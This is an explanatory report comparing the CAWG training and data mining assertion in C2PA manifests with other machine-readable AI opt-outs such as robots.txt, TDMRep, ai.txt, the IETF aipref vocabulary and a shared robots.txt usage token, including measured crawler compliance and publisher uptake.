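# The CAWG training and data mining assertion compared with other machine-readable AI opt-outs

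## How the CAWG assertion works

The CAWG training and data mining assertion is a short statement inside a media file about whether anyone may mine the file or use it for AI. A photographer's editing program can write it into a picture, and a crawler that downloads the picture can read it. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) publishes the specification, which extends a larger standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The C2PA format records the origin and editing history of photos, videos, sound recordings and PDFs.

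Creators want machine-readable opt-outs because machines collect the training data. Website owners, especially in news and finance, increasingly restrict crawlers for fear that AI companies will train on their pages, according to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026). The paper also points out that creators can't opt out every copy of a work, or opt out of every AI system, case by case, and that opting out is too late once a model has trained on the work.

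Article 4 of the 2019 EU copyright directive permits text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns, on works that the miner can lawfully access. The European Commission treats this exception as relevant to AI training. Rightsholders can exclude a work from the exception with a rights reservation, or opt-out, which can be machine-readable for works published online.

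A machine-readable AI opt-out can be stored in the file, at a web address or in a registry. IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, notes in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that file-based signals like the CAWG assertion stay with an image when people copy or share it. These signals can still be removed, however. A location-based signal, such as a website's robots.txt file, does not apply to copies elsewhere. A registry is a central list of works or addresses whose owners have opted out, and it works only if developers check it.

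### C2PA manifests

A C2PA manifest is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, usually stored inside the file. It contains assertions, which are labelled pieces of information such as which camera took the picture, which program cropped it, or a thumbnail. A single "claim" lists the assertions and describes the tool that built the manifest, and that tool then signs the claim. Signing certificates go to hardware and software that meet C2PA's rules (Perry and Scouten, 2025, *C2PA & CAWG*), so the signature identifies a product, such as a camera or an editing program, but not who used it.

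One assertion ties the manifest to its file. The tool hashes the file's bytes to produce a short code that changes if any of those bytes change, then stores the code in the manifest. It must skip the bytes that hold the manifest, since a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. The sample in *Writing assertions and actions*, developer documentation from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, skips 51,179 bytes.

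This protects less than the word "authenticity" suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of C2PA, identifies only two security guarantees in the specifications: checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the file outside the skipped bytes. The first guarantee is useful for an opt-out because nobody can change a "no" to a "yes" in the original manifest without breaking the signature. But if someone deletes the whole manifest, the file looks like one that never had a manifest.

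### From C2PA to CAWG

C2PA defined the training and data mining assertion in the 1.x versions of its specification but dropped it from version 2.0, according to the project scope of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Version 2.0, released in January 2024, also removed the assertions that identified people. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) reports that the drafters removed them because they wanted to keep the technical record of how a file was made separate from the question of who made it. CAWG started a month after version 2.0 appeared, partly to continue the identity work.

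Laurent Le Meur warned in March 2024, on the mailing list of another opt-out protocol, TDMRep, that the removal might lead readers to conclude C2PA had lost interest in the subject. Adobe's Rosenthol (2024) replied that the assertion had moved to the new group and was technically unchanged. The labels did change, because CAWG's specification is not a C2PA product and may not use the prefix "c2pa.". The assertion became cawg.training-mining, and software that looks only for the old name will miss it.

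CAWG joined the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards organisation, in March 2025, with Adobe's Eric Scouten as chair, according to DIF's *Welcoming Creator Assertions Working Group to DIF*. DIF ratified version 1.1 that May. Judging by DIF's *Progress Report from the Creator Assertions WG* of June 2025, the main change in the 1.1 round was in the group's identity specification. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten listed version 1.2 work on identity and metadata, but none on training and data mining.

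### Four uses, three answers

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (version 1.1, July 2024 draft) lists four predefined entries for the assertion. The Content Authenticity Initiative documents the same four for developers.

| Entry | Use it covers |
|---|---|
| cawg.data_mining | Extracting text or data to find patterns, trends and correlations, including text that software reads off an image |
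| cawg.ai_inference | Giving the file to an already trained model as input |
| cawg.ai_training | Training a model that does not generate media, such as a classifier or object detector |
| cawg.ai_generative_training | Training a model that could generate new media |

Despite its name, the "ai_training" entry covers only non-generative training, so a creator who refuses only that entry has not refused the training of image generators. CAWG treats generative training separately because it produces models that can create new works from existing ones, unlike the training of an object detector.

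Each entry takes one of three values: allowed, notAllowed or constrained. The last means that permission is not unconditional, and that anyone who wants to use the file may wish to contact the rightsholder. Without further information, software must treat "constrained" as "notAllowed". A photographer who objects to image generators, does not mind classifiers and will discuss data mining could write this (the notes after the slashes are explanations and not part of the format):

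```
"label": "cawg.training-mining",        // identifies the assertion
"data": { "entries": {
  "cawg.ai_generative_training": {
      "use": "notAllowed" },            // no image generators
  "cawg.ai_training": {
      "use": "allowed" },               // classifiers are fine
  "cawg.data_mining": {
      "use": "constrained",             // ask first
      "constraint_info": "Write to rights@example.org" }
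} }
```

All four entries are optional, and this photographer has taken no position on inference. Software can also add entries for other uses, as long as their names don't start with "cawg."

The explanatory field can hold the name of a licence, a link to a policy or any other text. The draft's joking example, "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'", is a condition that no crawler can be expected to work out. A careful developer would therefore have to treat every "constrained" as a refusal until a person had read the note. A smaller problem is that the draft spells the field "constraints_info" in its prose and "constraint_info" in its schema, and the developer documentation uses both spellings.

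### From the photographer to the crawler

Suppose the photographer exports the picture with these settings. The editing program writes the assertion, computes the hash, lists both in the claim, signs the claim and packs the manifest into the image file. A photo agency puts the file on its website.

A crawler won't find the assertion in the page's HTML, which contains the text, sometimes a written description of the image, and a link to the image file. *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, by Spawning, a company that built opt-out tools, stresses that crawling pages and scraping media are separate processes. The scraper must download the image from that link before it can find the manifest, check the signature and the hash, and look up the entry for its operator's intended use.

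The operator can read the photographer's refusal only after downloading the image, whereas a crawler that obeys robots.txt checks the rule before requesting it. The scraper also has to look for the manifest before processing the file, because a pipeline that first shrinks every image to a standard size is likely to destroy the refusal.

### Lost manifests

Two associations of technology companies have criticised the CAWG assertion on much the same grounds. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, has more than 2,300 members and set out its case in *TDM opt-out solutions* in January 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) followed in September with *Copyright & AI*, published on its policy site, the Disruptive Competition Project. Both represent companies that would have to honour the signal, but most of their points concern technical facts that anyone can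 check.

The hardest objection to answer is that the metadata disappears. CCIA writes that web platforms routinely strip it when they compress files, and Bitkom writes that this happens so often that copies with conflicting rights claims end up side by side. Sources with less at stake also report stripping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove C2PA credentials. Even a company that supports C2PA may remove them. The World Privacy Forum describes a large content delivery network (a service that stores and serves other companies' images) that discards existing credentials unless the customer turns on the setting that preserves them.

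CCIA's further claim that anyone can alter embedded metadata is true of ordinary metadata fields but goes too far for a C2PA manifest, where checking software would detect the change. A determined person can, however, remove the manifest and sign a new one with the opposite answer.

C2PA has methods for recovering a lost manifest. A creator's software can keep a copy in an outside repository and link the picture to it with an invisible watermark in the pixels or with a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture's appearance rather than its exact bytes. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Tech Brew (2024) that the company's combination of watermark, fingerprint and metadata survives a screenshot, and even a photo of a screen. *Content ARCs* (2025) describes DECORAIT, a system that applies the idea directly to opt-outs. It fingerprints an image and looks up in a decentralised registry whether the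 creator opted in or out.

The World Privacy Forum points out that repeated compression and format changes can spoil a fingerprint match, that few outside repositories exist, and that it is unsettled who should run and pay for them. Developers would also have to query a repository about every image they collect without a manifest, because a scraper cannot tell whether the image's credentials were stripped or never existed. The file-based signal would then work as a registry, and Bitkom's complaint that item-by-item registry lookups do not scale to the whole web would apply to it too.

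Open Future, a European think tank, comes down in between. It considers the assertion mature, well documented and, in principle, granular. In Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), its reply to the Commission, it calls the assertion valuable for media files that move through managed pipelines but insufficient on its own, because metadata in individual files suits dynamic web content badly and is vulnerable once a file leaves a controlled environment. (Its author, Paul Keller, co-edits the vocabulary draft of a competing effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force.)

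The assertion's advantage over robots.txt seems fairly narrow. On a photo agency's own website, a robots.txt file could serve much of the same purpose. Embedding the opt-out in the file helps mainly with copies published elsewhere, but the manifest that carries it is least likely to survive a repost on social media. The assertion is more useful when, for example, a newspaper licenses the agency's photo and keeps the metadata when it publishes. The photographer has no control over that newspaper's robots.txt, but the assertion would still be in the file. Written journalism benefits much less, since an article on a web page is not a media file and plain text files cannot hold an embedded manifest.

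### Signers, owners and people at risk

CCIA and Bitkom both object that a C2PA signature identifies the signer, not the copyright owner. CCIA gives the example of a picture signed by a camera when a photo agency holds the rights. Bitkom adds that the problem is worse for composite works, where one file contains material from several sources.

C2PA distinguishes "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which the signing tool passes on from elsewhere. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that developers commonly configure the CAWG assertion as gathered, because it relies on what a person typed in. The signature then confirms that the opt-out was in the manifest at signing, but the signer does not vouch for its truth.

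A false "allowed" is more serious than a false refusal. A thief could use it to make someone else's photograph look available for training, whereas a stranger who falsely refuses permission deprives a developer of one picture. But website operators also don't prove that they own every picture on their pages before they write a robots.txt file, and people don't usually treat that as a reason to ignore the file.

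With CAWG's identity assertion, a photographer or publisher can use their own credential to sign a list of other assertions in the same manifest, which can include the opt-out. The signature proves the signer's identity, which gives a developer someone to ask, but it doesn't prove that the signer owns the copyright.

It also leads to the charge CCIA emphasizes most, that enforcing copyright through C2PA would attach personal data to files and endanger journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents. The concern has some basis, since C2PA's own analysis of possible harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, considers governments that issue certificates to all citizens and then use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists. But the objection does not apply to the opt-out, because none of its four entries includes a name. A separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity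 Assertion* (2024), covers identity. It describes information that people can add to a manifest, which Perry and Scouten call optional, for those who wish to identify themselves.

Products can be stricter than the specification. According to Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference* (2025), users of its Content Authenticity app must include a verified name or at least one linked social media account before they can select the preference against generative AI. A dissident photographer who uses that app has to choose between anonymity and the opt-out. Software changes can't fully remove this conflict, because making an opt-out easier to trace to its owner also makes that person easier to find.

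### Statements that go stale

If a photographer sells the rights to a picture or changes their mind about training after thousands of copies have gone out, those copies still carry the old assertion. CCIA and Bitkom both raise this problem, and CAWG has no finished remedy. The explanatory field is a partial remedy because it can link to a policy that the owner updates, but a crawler then has to fetch and interpret that policy.

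CAWG has discussed the problem mostly as an identity problem. In its June 2025 report, the Decentralized Identity Foundation asks whether a file could contain a placeholder that leads to later statements, including consent policies that change over time, and warns that the complexity may delay such features. Perry and Scouten describe an "identity hook", a key pair that software would create for each file so that the file's creator could later prove authorship and attach new information. They present it in their slides as a proposal under discussion for version 1.3 of the identity assertion.

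A 2026 proposal within CAWG would turn the training and data mining assertion into a family of consent assertions. Its description of the present assertion as a binary choice is wrong, because "constrained" is a third value. Its criticism of the assertion's scope is stronger, since the four entries concern only mining and AI, while a performer may also want to specify who can use a recording, for what purpose, and on which conditions. Each new category would be a simple flag in the file, with an optional link to a registry that holds the full terms. Those terms could then change after publication, but reading them would require another lookup.

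The group has a Consent Task Force that meets every two weeks, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions Working Group*. Its chair, the actor Erik Passoja, says a video game company reused his scanned likeness from one role for a character in violent multiplayer combat. In *Legislation Presentation*, Passoja (2026) calls the result so far a "working spec" for machine-readable consent. His questions for performers go well beyond opting out of AI training and cover digital characters, derivative works, intimate scenes and the right to revoke permission.

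### Who reads the assertion

IPTC (2025) recommends the assertion for C2PA-signed images and video, alongside robots.txt and other measures. Hardly any rightsholders use it. In IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a count of publishers' websites, IPTC's own site was the only one of 502 that had the assertion.

Adobe names Spawning and its own image generator, Firefly, as supporting the preference setting it stores in a file's C2PA credentials. Firefly shows an error message when a user uploads a marked picture as a style reference, and Adobe Stock, the image library on which Firefly trains, does not accept marked pictures. Blocking style references restricts inference rather than training, so the vocabulary's broad scope already has a practical use, although Bitkom criticises it for going beyond what the EU's AI Act needs. Firefly's support is weak evidence that AI companies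 will respect opt-outs on the open web, because Adobe says it trains the model only on licensed content. Spawning's support may now have little effect, since Open Future reported that by January 2026 the company's tools for its own opt-out systems were no longer publicly available.

When Adobe launched the app's public beta in 2025, a journalist asked Parsons whether any other AI company had said it would respect the preference. Parsons said none had, according to Creative Boom's *Why I think Adobe's approach to AI is worth supporting*. Since then, no other AI developer or dataset builder appears to have said publicly that it reads the CAWG assertion.

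## Opt-outs kept outside the file: robots.txt, TDMRep, ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry

Some AI companies promise to read robots.txt, but none promises to read the CAWG assertion. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies that promise to read robots.txt. Robots.txt is also far more common than TDMRep, ai.txt or any other opt-out, although it was not designed with AI in mind.

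### robots.txt

A robots.txt file is a plain text file at the top level of a website, and whoever runs the site controls it. The format dates from 1994, when websites needed a way to steer early crawlers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised it in 2022 as RFC 9309. Each block names a crawler and lists the paths that it may or may not fetch:

```
User-agent: GPTBot      # OpenAI's crawler for training data
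Disallow: /             # may fetch nothing

User-agent: *           # every crawler not named above
Disallow: /drafts/      # may fetch everything else
```

A crawler follows the block that names it, or the block with the asterisk if none does. GPTBot has to stay out of this site, but an AI crawler unknown to the owner may fetch everything except the drafts. EDRLab's page *TDMRep* argues that listing every AI crawler would be overwhelming, since there may be thousands and some don't use a name of their own. EDRLab is a reading-technology lab, and its director edits TDMRep, a rival protocol. The owner could ban every crawler and make exceptions for search engines, but that would also shut out new search engines.

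The rules in robots.txt cover only the fetching of a page, not its later use. If a company uses one crawler for both search and training, a site has to accept both or neither. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment protocol, Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, describes the choice for a small site as allowing AI training or losing discoverability. Some AI companies ease this problem by running separate crawlers, and news publishers treat them differently. In IPTC's Metawatch survey, 38.1% of publishers block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 20.0% block its search crawler. The figures for Anthropic's two crawlers are almost the same as OpenAI's.

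Training data also reaches AI companies through third parties. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the main source of web data for training, and its crawler has a name of its own, CCBot. A site that blocks GPTBot but forgets CCBot may still end up in OpenAI's training data. This is a common gap: among sites that block AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also block CCBot, according to Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*

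Photographers don't control robots.txt on other people's sites, and often the sites' owners don't write it either. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026 and found AI opt-outs on 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones, almost all of them in robots.txt. Most of the difference comes from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that preselects a refusal of AI training for its customers' shops. Without Shoptet's default, the Czech figure would be 0.84%. On platforms where owners must switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of sites have one. A developer can therefore learn little from a Czech shop's refusal about what the shopkeeper wants, and even less about what the person who took the product photos wants.

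### Do AI crawlers obey it?

In early 2025, Kim and colleagues tested compliance on a busy website at their university. They used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each: the site's ordinary file, one that asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, one that closed everything except a single directory, and one that closed the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight search-related crawlers. They scored each crawler by the share of its requests that followed the rules. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant.

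| Crawler | Company | Promises to comply | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 2.8% |

GPTBot's poor score under the partial ban is odd, given its perfect score under the stricter one. It may have been using an old copy of the file, since some crawlers check robots.txt only occasionally. Applebot's result is also hard to interpret, because it can't be determined from the logs whether Apple broke its promise, an impostor used Applebot's name, or Applebot applied the rules meant for the exempted search engines.

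The test covered only one site, and some of these crawlers did not visit often. It is also most informative about crawlers that identify themselves. Fifteen of the 47 bots in the full-ban test never requested robots.txt. "Headless" browsers, which load pages without displaying them and are popular with scrapers, obeyed the full ban in 1.1% of their requests. A robots.txt opt-out seems to work reasonably well against a few large companies that have promised to respect it, and poorly against everyone else.

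Those promises may not cover fetchers, the separate programs that AI companies may use to read a web page when someone asks a chatbot about it. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran test websites in autumn 2026 and asked AI services questions about their pages. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and the researchers could not attribute any request for it to xAI's fetcher. Because the test sites allowed every crawler, the experiment shows which fetchers check the rules but not whether they obey a ban, though a fetcher that never reads the file could obey one only by accident.

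OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to page visits that a person starts. In CAWG's terms, these visits are inference rather than training, so OpenAI can ignore robots.txt for them and still keep GPTBot, its training crawler, out of sites that ban it. xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser, so site owners have no name to list in robots.txt.

An owner who wants to enforce an opt-out needs a firewall. *Best Practices on AI opt-out* (Quinn, 2025), a presentation by IPTC's managing director, calls firewalls the most effective option because they also stop crawlers that ignore robots.txt. However, they take a lot of work to maintain, and a fetcher that looks like a browser is harder to detect.

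### TDMRep

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is built around the EU copyright directive. A community group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first version in 2022 and the latest in May 2024, but TDMRep is not a W3C standard. Most of the group's 55 members represent publishers.

The protocol has two properties, which Le Meur (2024), in *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)*, defines. The flag tdm-reservation is 1 if the owner reserves the right to mine the content and 0 if not. The optional tdm-policy is a link to information about getting permission. A publisher can put both in a file called tdmrep.json on the web server, in the HTTP header that the server sends along with a page or picture, or in a tag in a page's HTML. The file can set different rules for different parts of a site:

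```
[
  { "location": "/articles/",
    "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "https://example.org/policy.json" },
  { "location": "/press-photos/",
    "tdm-reservation": 0 }
]
```

A publisher can use a TDMRep file to let anyone mine its press photos while requiring permission to mine its articles. Mining software must check this file before it starts scraping. An HTTP header overrides the file, and an HTML tag overrides both, so the publisher can make an exception for a single page. A crawler can request a picture's header without downloading the picture, which is an advantage over the CAWG assertion.

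Publishers can set TDMRep's two properties by location, but they can also write them into EPUB and PDF files. There the properties override everything else and stay with an ebook as it moves between shops. The TDMRep group has not studied images, sound or video, according to EDRLab. The CAWG assertion is most useful for these formats.

The policy can be an ordinary web page or a JSON file in the Open Digital Rights Language, a format for describing permissions. It can give the owner's contact details and require a miner to get consent or pay. This is close to CAWG's "constrained" value.

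CCIA, the technology trade association, criticizes both TDMRep and the CAWG assertion in a Disruptive Competition Project article. It argues that TDMRep's location-based controls add nothing to robots.txt and can contradict it, for example when a site sets tdm-reservation to 1 but allows GPTBot in robots.txt. It also says the policy files are legal terms in JSON that no crawler can turn into instructions at web scale.

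The W3C TDMRep Community Group had answered the first charge in November 2025, before CCIA made it. Its slide presentation, *TDM Reservation Protocol*, says that TDMRep "Does not state NO, but RIGHTS RESERVED". A robots.txt ban tells a crawler not to fetch a page, whereas a TDMRep reservation lets the crawler fetch it but tells its operator that the EU's general permission to mine does not apply. The reservation can also state where to ask for a licence, and it applies to every miner, including those whose names the publisher doesn't know. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, has no equivalent, though the IETF is working on additions to robots.txt that would state purposes.

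CCIA is therefore wrong that TDMRep adds nothing, but its example does show a contradiction. GPTBot collects training data, so it makes little sense to allow it in robots.txt while reserving mining rights in TDMRep. TDMRep's order of precedence doesn't resolve the conflict, because it covers only TDMRep's own carriers. A search crawler, by contrast, could respect both signals by fetching the page and not mining it for other purposes. The complaint about policy files matters less, because a developer who can't process the terms can still obey the flag, though it then loses a work it might have been able to license.

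The flag also doesn't let a publisher opt out of generative AI alone. The publisher has to reserve all text and data mining, and the group acknowledges in its own slides that people see TDMRep as all or nothing.

Reported uptake of TDMRep depends heavily on which websites are examined. EDRLab, which has an interest in the protocol's success, cites an automatic review that found it on 143 of the top 250 French websites, and names Elsevier and Hachette Livre among its users. Open Future saw only limited use, mainly by news publishers close to the project. Lawenda studied five countries, not including France, and found opt-out files on between one and 173 domains in each.

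AI companies have shown even less interest. In March 2026 someone asked the group how to reserve rights in code stored on GitHub, where users don't control the server. Le Meur (2026) replied that discussions with GitHub had not produced a specific method, and that AI companies were not adhering to new ways of expressing opt-outs.

### ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry

Creators without a website could use Spawning's Do Not Train registry. They could search for their works among indexed training data on the company's search site, Have I Been Trained, and mark those they wanted developers to leave out of future datasets. A photographer could object to a copy on somebody else's site, which neither robots.txt nor TDMRep's website signals allow. Website owners could register a whole domain.

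ai.txt was an alternative to registering a domain, as Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains. The owner put a file at the top level of the site, with separate rules for different types of content. Spawning designed it for scraping rather than crawling. The distinction matters because some image datasets, such as LAION-5B, contain only links, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Their owners may have changed their minds since a crawler first visited.

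Spawning also gave developers a software package, Data Diligence, that checked several kinds of opt-out. The company compared the opt-outs to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but cover most of a sandwich when stacked.

The Do Not Train registry received several million entries early on, according to Open Future, while use of ai.txt was "very limited and sporadic". There is little evidence that developers honoured either. EDRLab reports that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and unnamed "others" used a Spawning interface for checking opt-outs. This shows that Stability AI could look up opt-outs, but not how many works it excluded as a result.

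Open Future wrote that by January 2026 neither project appeared to be actively maintained and that the public could no longer access the registry. An undated catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, describes the site as under maintenance and gives September 2025 as the date of its latest update. There is no sign that the registry has reopened.

When a registry closes, every refusal in it becomes useless at once, including those of creators who had no other way to object, whereas a robots.txt file keeps working for as long as its website does. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, the European Commission, which has studied the feasibility of a public registry, would face the same risk if it built one.

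Other text files have had no more force. Files named ai.txt no longer all follow Spawning's format. Lawenda found that a vendor had placed an ai.txt with a plain-language refusal on many Slovak sites. A publisher can also refuse training for a whole site by adding the line "datatrainingallowed=no" to trust.txt, another file on the web server.

### What news publishers use

IPTC's Metawatch survey also covers an opt-out inside the file, the IPTC/PLUS Data Mining field. The field is ordinary metadata in an image or video, so a photographer can add it without C2PA software. However, it is unsigned and is lost when a platform strips metadata. IPTC created the field with the PLUS Coalition, an image-licensing group, and also helped create TDMRep, but the survey's results are unfavorable to both.

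| Opt-out | News publishers |
|---|---|
| Block GPTBot in robots.txt | 38.1% |
| Block no AI crawler in robots.txt | 50.9% |
| IPTC/PLUS field in at least one sampled image | 14 of 547 |
| tdmrep.json file | 9 |
| ai.txt file | 3 |
| CAWG assertion in at least one sampled image | 1 of 502 (IPTC itself) |

The totals differ because the pages come from different snapshots. The main page's text also gives 504 publishers, while its table of blocked crawlers adds up to 509. An older count found four ai.txt files. These differences don't affect the gap between robots.txt and the other opt-outs.

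Publishers that use robots.txt against AI tend to block many crawlers. Nearly a quarter of the publishers surveyed block more than 20 of the 63 AI crawlers that IPTC tracks, while only 7.3% block between one and five. TDMRep mostly supplements robots.txt, since eight of the nine sites with a tdmrep.json file also block at least one AI crawler.

The figures for images are less certain. IPTC checks only a sample of each publisher's pictures, so it can miss a site that marks only some of them. Of the 14 publishers IPTC lists with the IPTC/PLUS field, eight had just one or two marked images. Those marks may have come with the pictures, perhaps from an agency, rather than from the publisher's own policy.

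The survey also covers only news publishers, for whom robots.txt is an easy choice because they run their own websites. It leaves out the freelance photographers, illustrators and musicians who depend on other people's sites and have more reason to want an opt-out in the file.

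## What the signals mean and what happens when they conflict

Many publishers want search engines to index their pages but don't want AI companies to train on them. Robots.txt, TDMRep and the CAWG assertion all express this poorly, because robots.txt sets rules by crawler rather than by how the content is used, TDMRep has a single flag for all mining, and CAWG has no entry for search. The IETF, the standards body behind robots.txt, set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025 to agree on common terms.

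*AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts* includes the charter of the IETF's aipref group, which calls for a vocabulary of uses, ways to attach preferences to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The charter excludes enforcement, registries and audits of AI training. The group has two drafts, one for the vocabulary and one for attaching it to web content.

### Attaching a preference

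Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, give websites two methods. A server can send an HTTP header called Content-Usage along with a page or picture, or the site can add Content-Usage lines to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/                         # don't fetch these
Content-Usage: train-ai=n                  # no generative training
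Content-Usage: /press-photos/ train-ai=y   # except on press photos
```

Allow and Disallow still govern what a crawler may fetch, while Content-Usage covers what its operator may do with the content afterwards. A crawler uses the robots.txt file that is current when it fetches a page, so a later refusal does not apply to pages it already has.

The design is awkward for sites that already block AI crawlers. A crawler with its own group of rules in robots.txt ignores the general group, including any Content-Usage lines there, so the site has to repeat its refusal for each crawler it names. A path that a crawler may not fetch has no usage preference. By banning GPTBot, a site therefore expresses no preference about how OpenAI may use copies of the same pages from Common Crawl.

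According to the draft, preferences embedded in files should also be effective because the metadata always stays with the content. This is optimistic, since platforms often strip metadata. The draft doesn't define a way to embed preferences because each file format might need its own. The CAWG assertion could provide one for media files if the two vocabularies matched. Illyes and Thomson (2026) published version 05 in August, and the draft is still with the working group.

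### The IETF vocabulary

Version 07 of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), published on 19 August, had two categories, training and search. Version 08 (Keller and Thomson, 2026) added a third for AI use in September.

| Label | Use it covers |
|---|---|
| train-ai | Changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model |
| ai-use | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly |
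| search | Selecting content and directing users to its location, with a link and without generated summaries |

The search category overrides the other two. A site that states "train-ai=n, search=y" still lets a search company train a model on its pages, as long as the company uses the model and its outputs only for search of this kind.

A site can allow or disallow each category of use, or leave the category out. Software that reads the statement gets a result of "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown" for each category. The draft doesn't specify how a developer should treat "unknown", although this will be the result for most of the web.

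If a developer finds several statements about the same work and has no other way to resolve a conflict, it checks them separately for each category of use. A use is disallowed if any statement disallows it, allowed if at least one statement allows it and none disallows it, and unknown otherwise.

Under this rule, if someone attaches a false "allowed" to a stolen photograph, the owner's refusal still applies as long as the developer finds it. But the rule also makes exceptions difficult. If a publisher refuses training across its site, a photographer can't permit training on one picture by writing "allowed" in its manifest, although a licence or other agreement can still override the refusal. TDMRep, by contrast, lets a tag on a single page override the site-wide setting.

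Both versions carry a notice that their contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" of the working group. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reported in early November that the group was still discussing some of the wording on training and had mostly agreed, provisionally, on search. The argument over AI use was still heated.

### Why agreement has been slow

The group first planned to submit both drafts for publication in August 2025. According to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, it then moved the date to August 2026, which has also passed.

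Paul Keller, the vocabulary's co-editor, wrote in December 2025 that work on it had largely stalled. In Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, Keller blames deep divisions between the participants and differences between legal systems. In the EU, an opt-out has a defined legal status, and the copyright framework protects some public-interest uses from being overridden. A definition that is only a request in one country might therefore determine whether a training run is lawful in another.

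The group has responded mostly by removing terms. In June 2025, the draft by Keller and Thomson (2025) had five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search and AI inference. Four of these closely resembled CAWG's entries. By December, only search and "foundation model production" were left. Participants then argued over whether the second should mention fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model (IETF, *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*, 2026).

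Search has been difficult because essentially all search now has AI underneath, as co-chair Mark Nottingham said at a March 2026 session. Some participants feared that sites refusing AI training would disappear from search results. The minutes (IETF, 2026) also show that an earlier candidate for the third category, "ai-output", had seemed promising until people criticised it. The chairs said they were now trying to finish a minimum viable product.

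Participants also disagree about when someone may ignore a preference. The December 2025 version by Keller and Thomson (2025) listed examples such as making captions for disabled people, preserving web history and detecting harmful uploads. The current text has no such list and says only that it doesn't address what might justify ignoring a preference. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in defence of automated access. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) describes such access as a central benefit of an open internet because people use it to find, preserve and analyse information.

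### Content Signals, RSL and the shared token

Companies introduced their own signals without waiting for the IETF. In September 2025 Cloudflare launched Content Signals, an extension of robots.txt with the categories ai-train, ai-input and search. In December the RSL Collective, an initiative supported mainly by US online publishers and content delivery networks, released version 1.0 of Really Simple Licensing (RSL). An RSL site uses robots.txt or an HTTP header to point crawlers to a licence file, which can also state a price.

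RSL arranges its terms in a hierarchy. "All" covers every kind of automated processing, "ai-all" covers any use by AI systems, and narrower terms cover training, input and indexing. Keller compares "all" to text and data mining in EU law. He also warns that without open standards, intermediaries could use opt-outs to charge for each crawl of the open web.

A third alternative has stronger backing. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed a robots.txt block that names a use where a crawler's name would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the example from the proposal:

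```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /               # no AI training on this site
Allow: /press-kit/        # except on the press kit
```

The proposal borrows the IETF's definition of training but doesn't need the new Content-Usage line. This helps in practice because Google's robots.txt software discards lines it doesn't recognise. Here "Disallow" refers to training, not fetching, so a crawler can obey this block and still download the page. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) states that the general block with an asterisk never counts as a training preference. Robots.txt files written before the proposal therefore state no preference under it.

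When they backed the token, none of the four companies had announced that they were honouring it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. Anthropic has begun work but has given no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the company aims to implement the token "in the coming months" and will keep its existing crawler controls. Sasson notes that OpenAI hasn't explained which rule applies if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token.

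The companies also disagree on what the refusal covers. Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, its existing control for both training and grounding (giving a model web content while it answers a question). In IETF terms, a site that writes "train-ai=n" will also get much of the effect of "ai-use=n" at Google. Microsoft will apply the refusal only to training and offer a separate preference for grounding.

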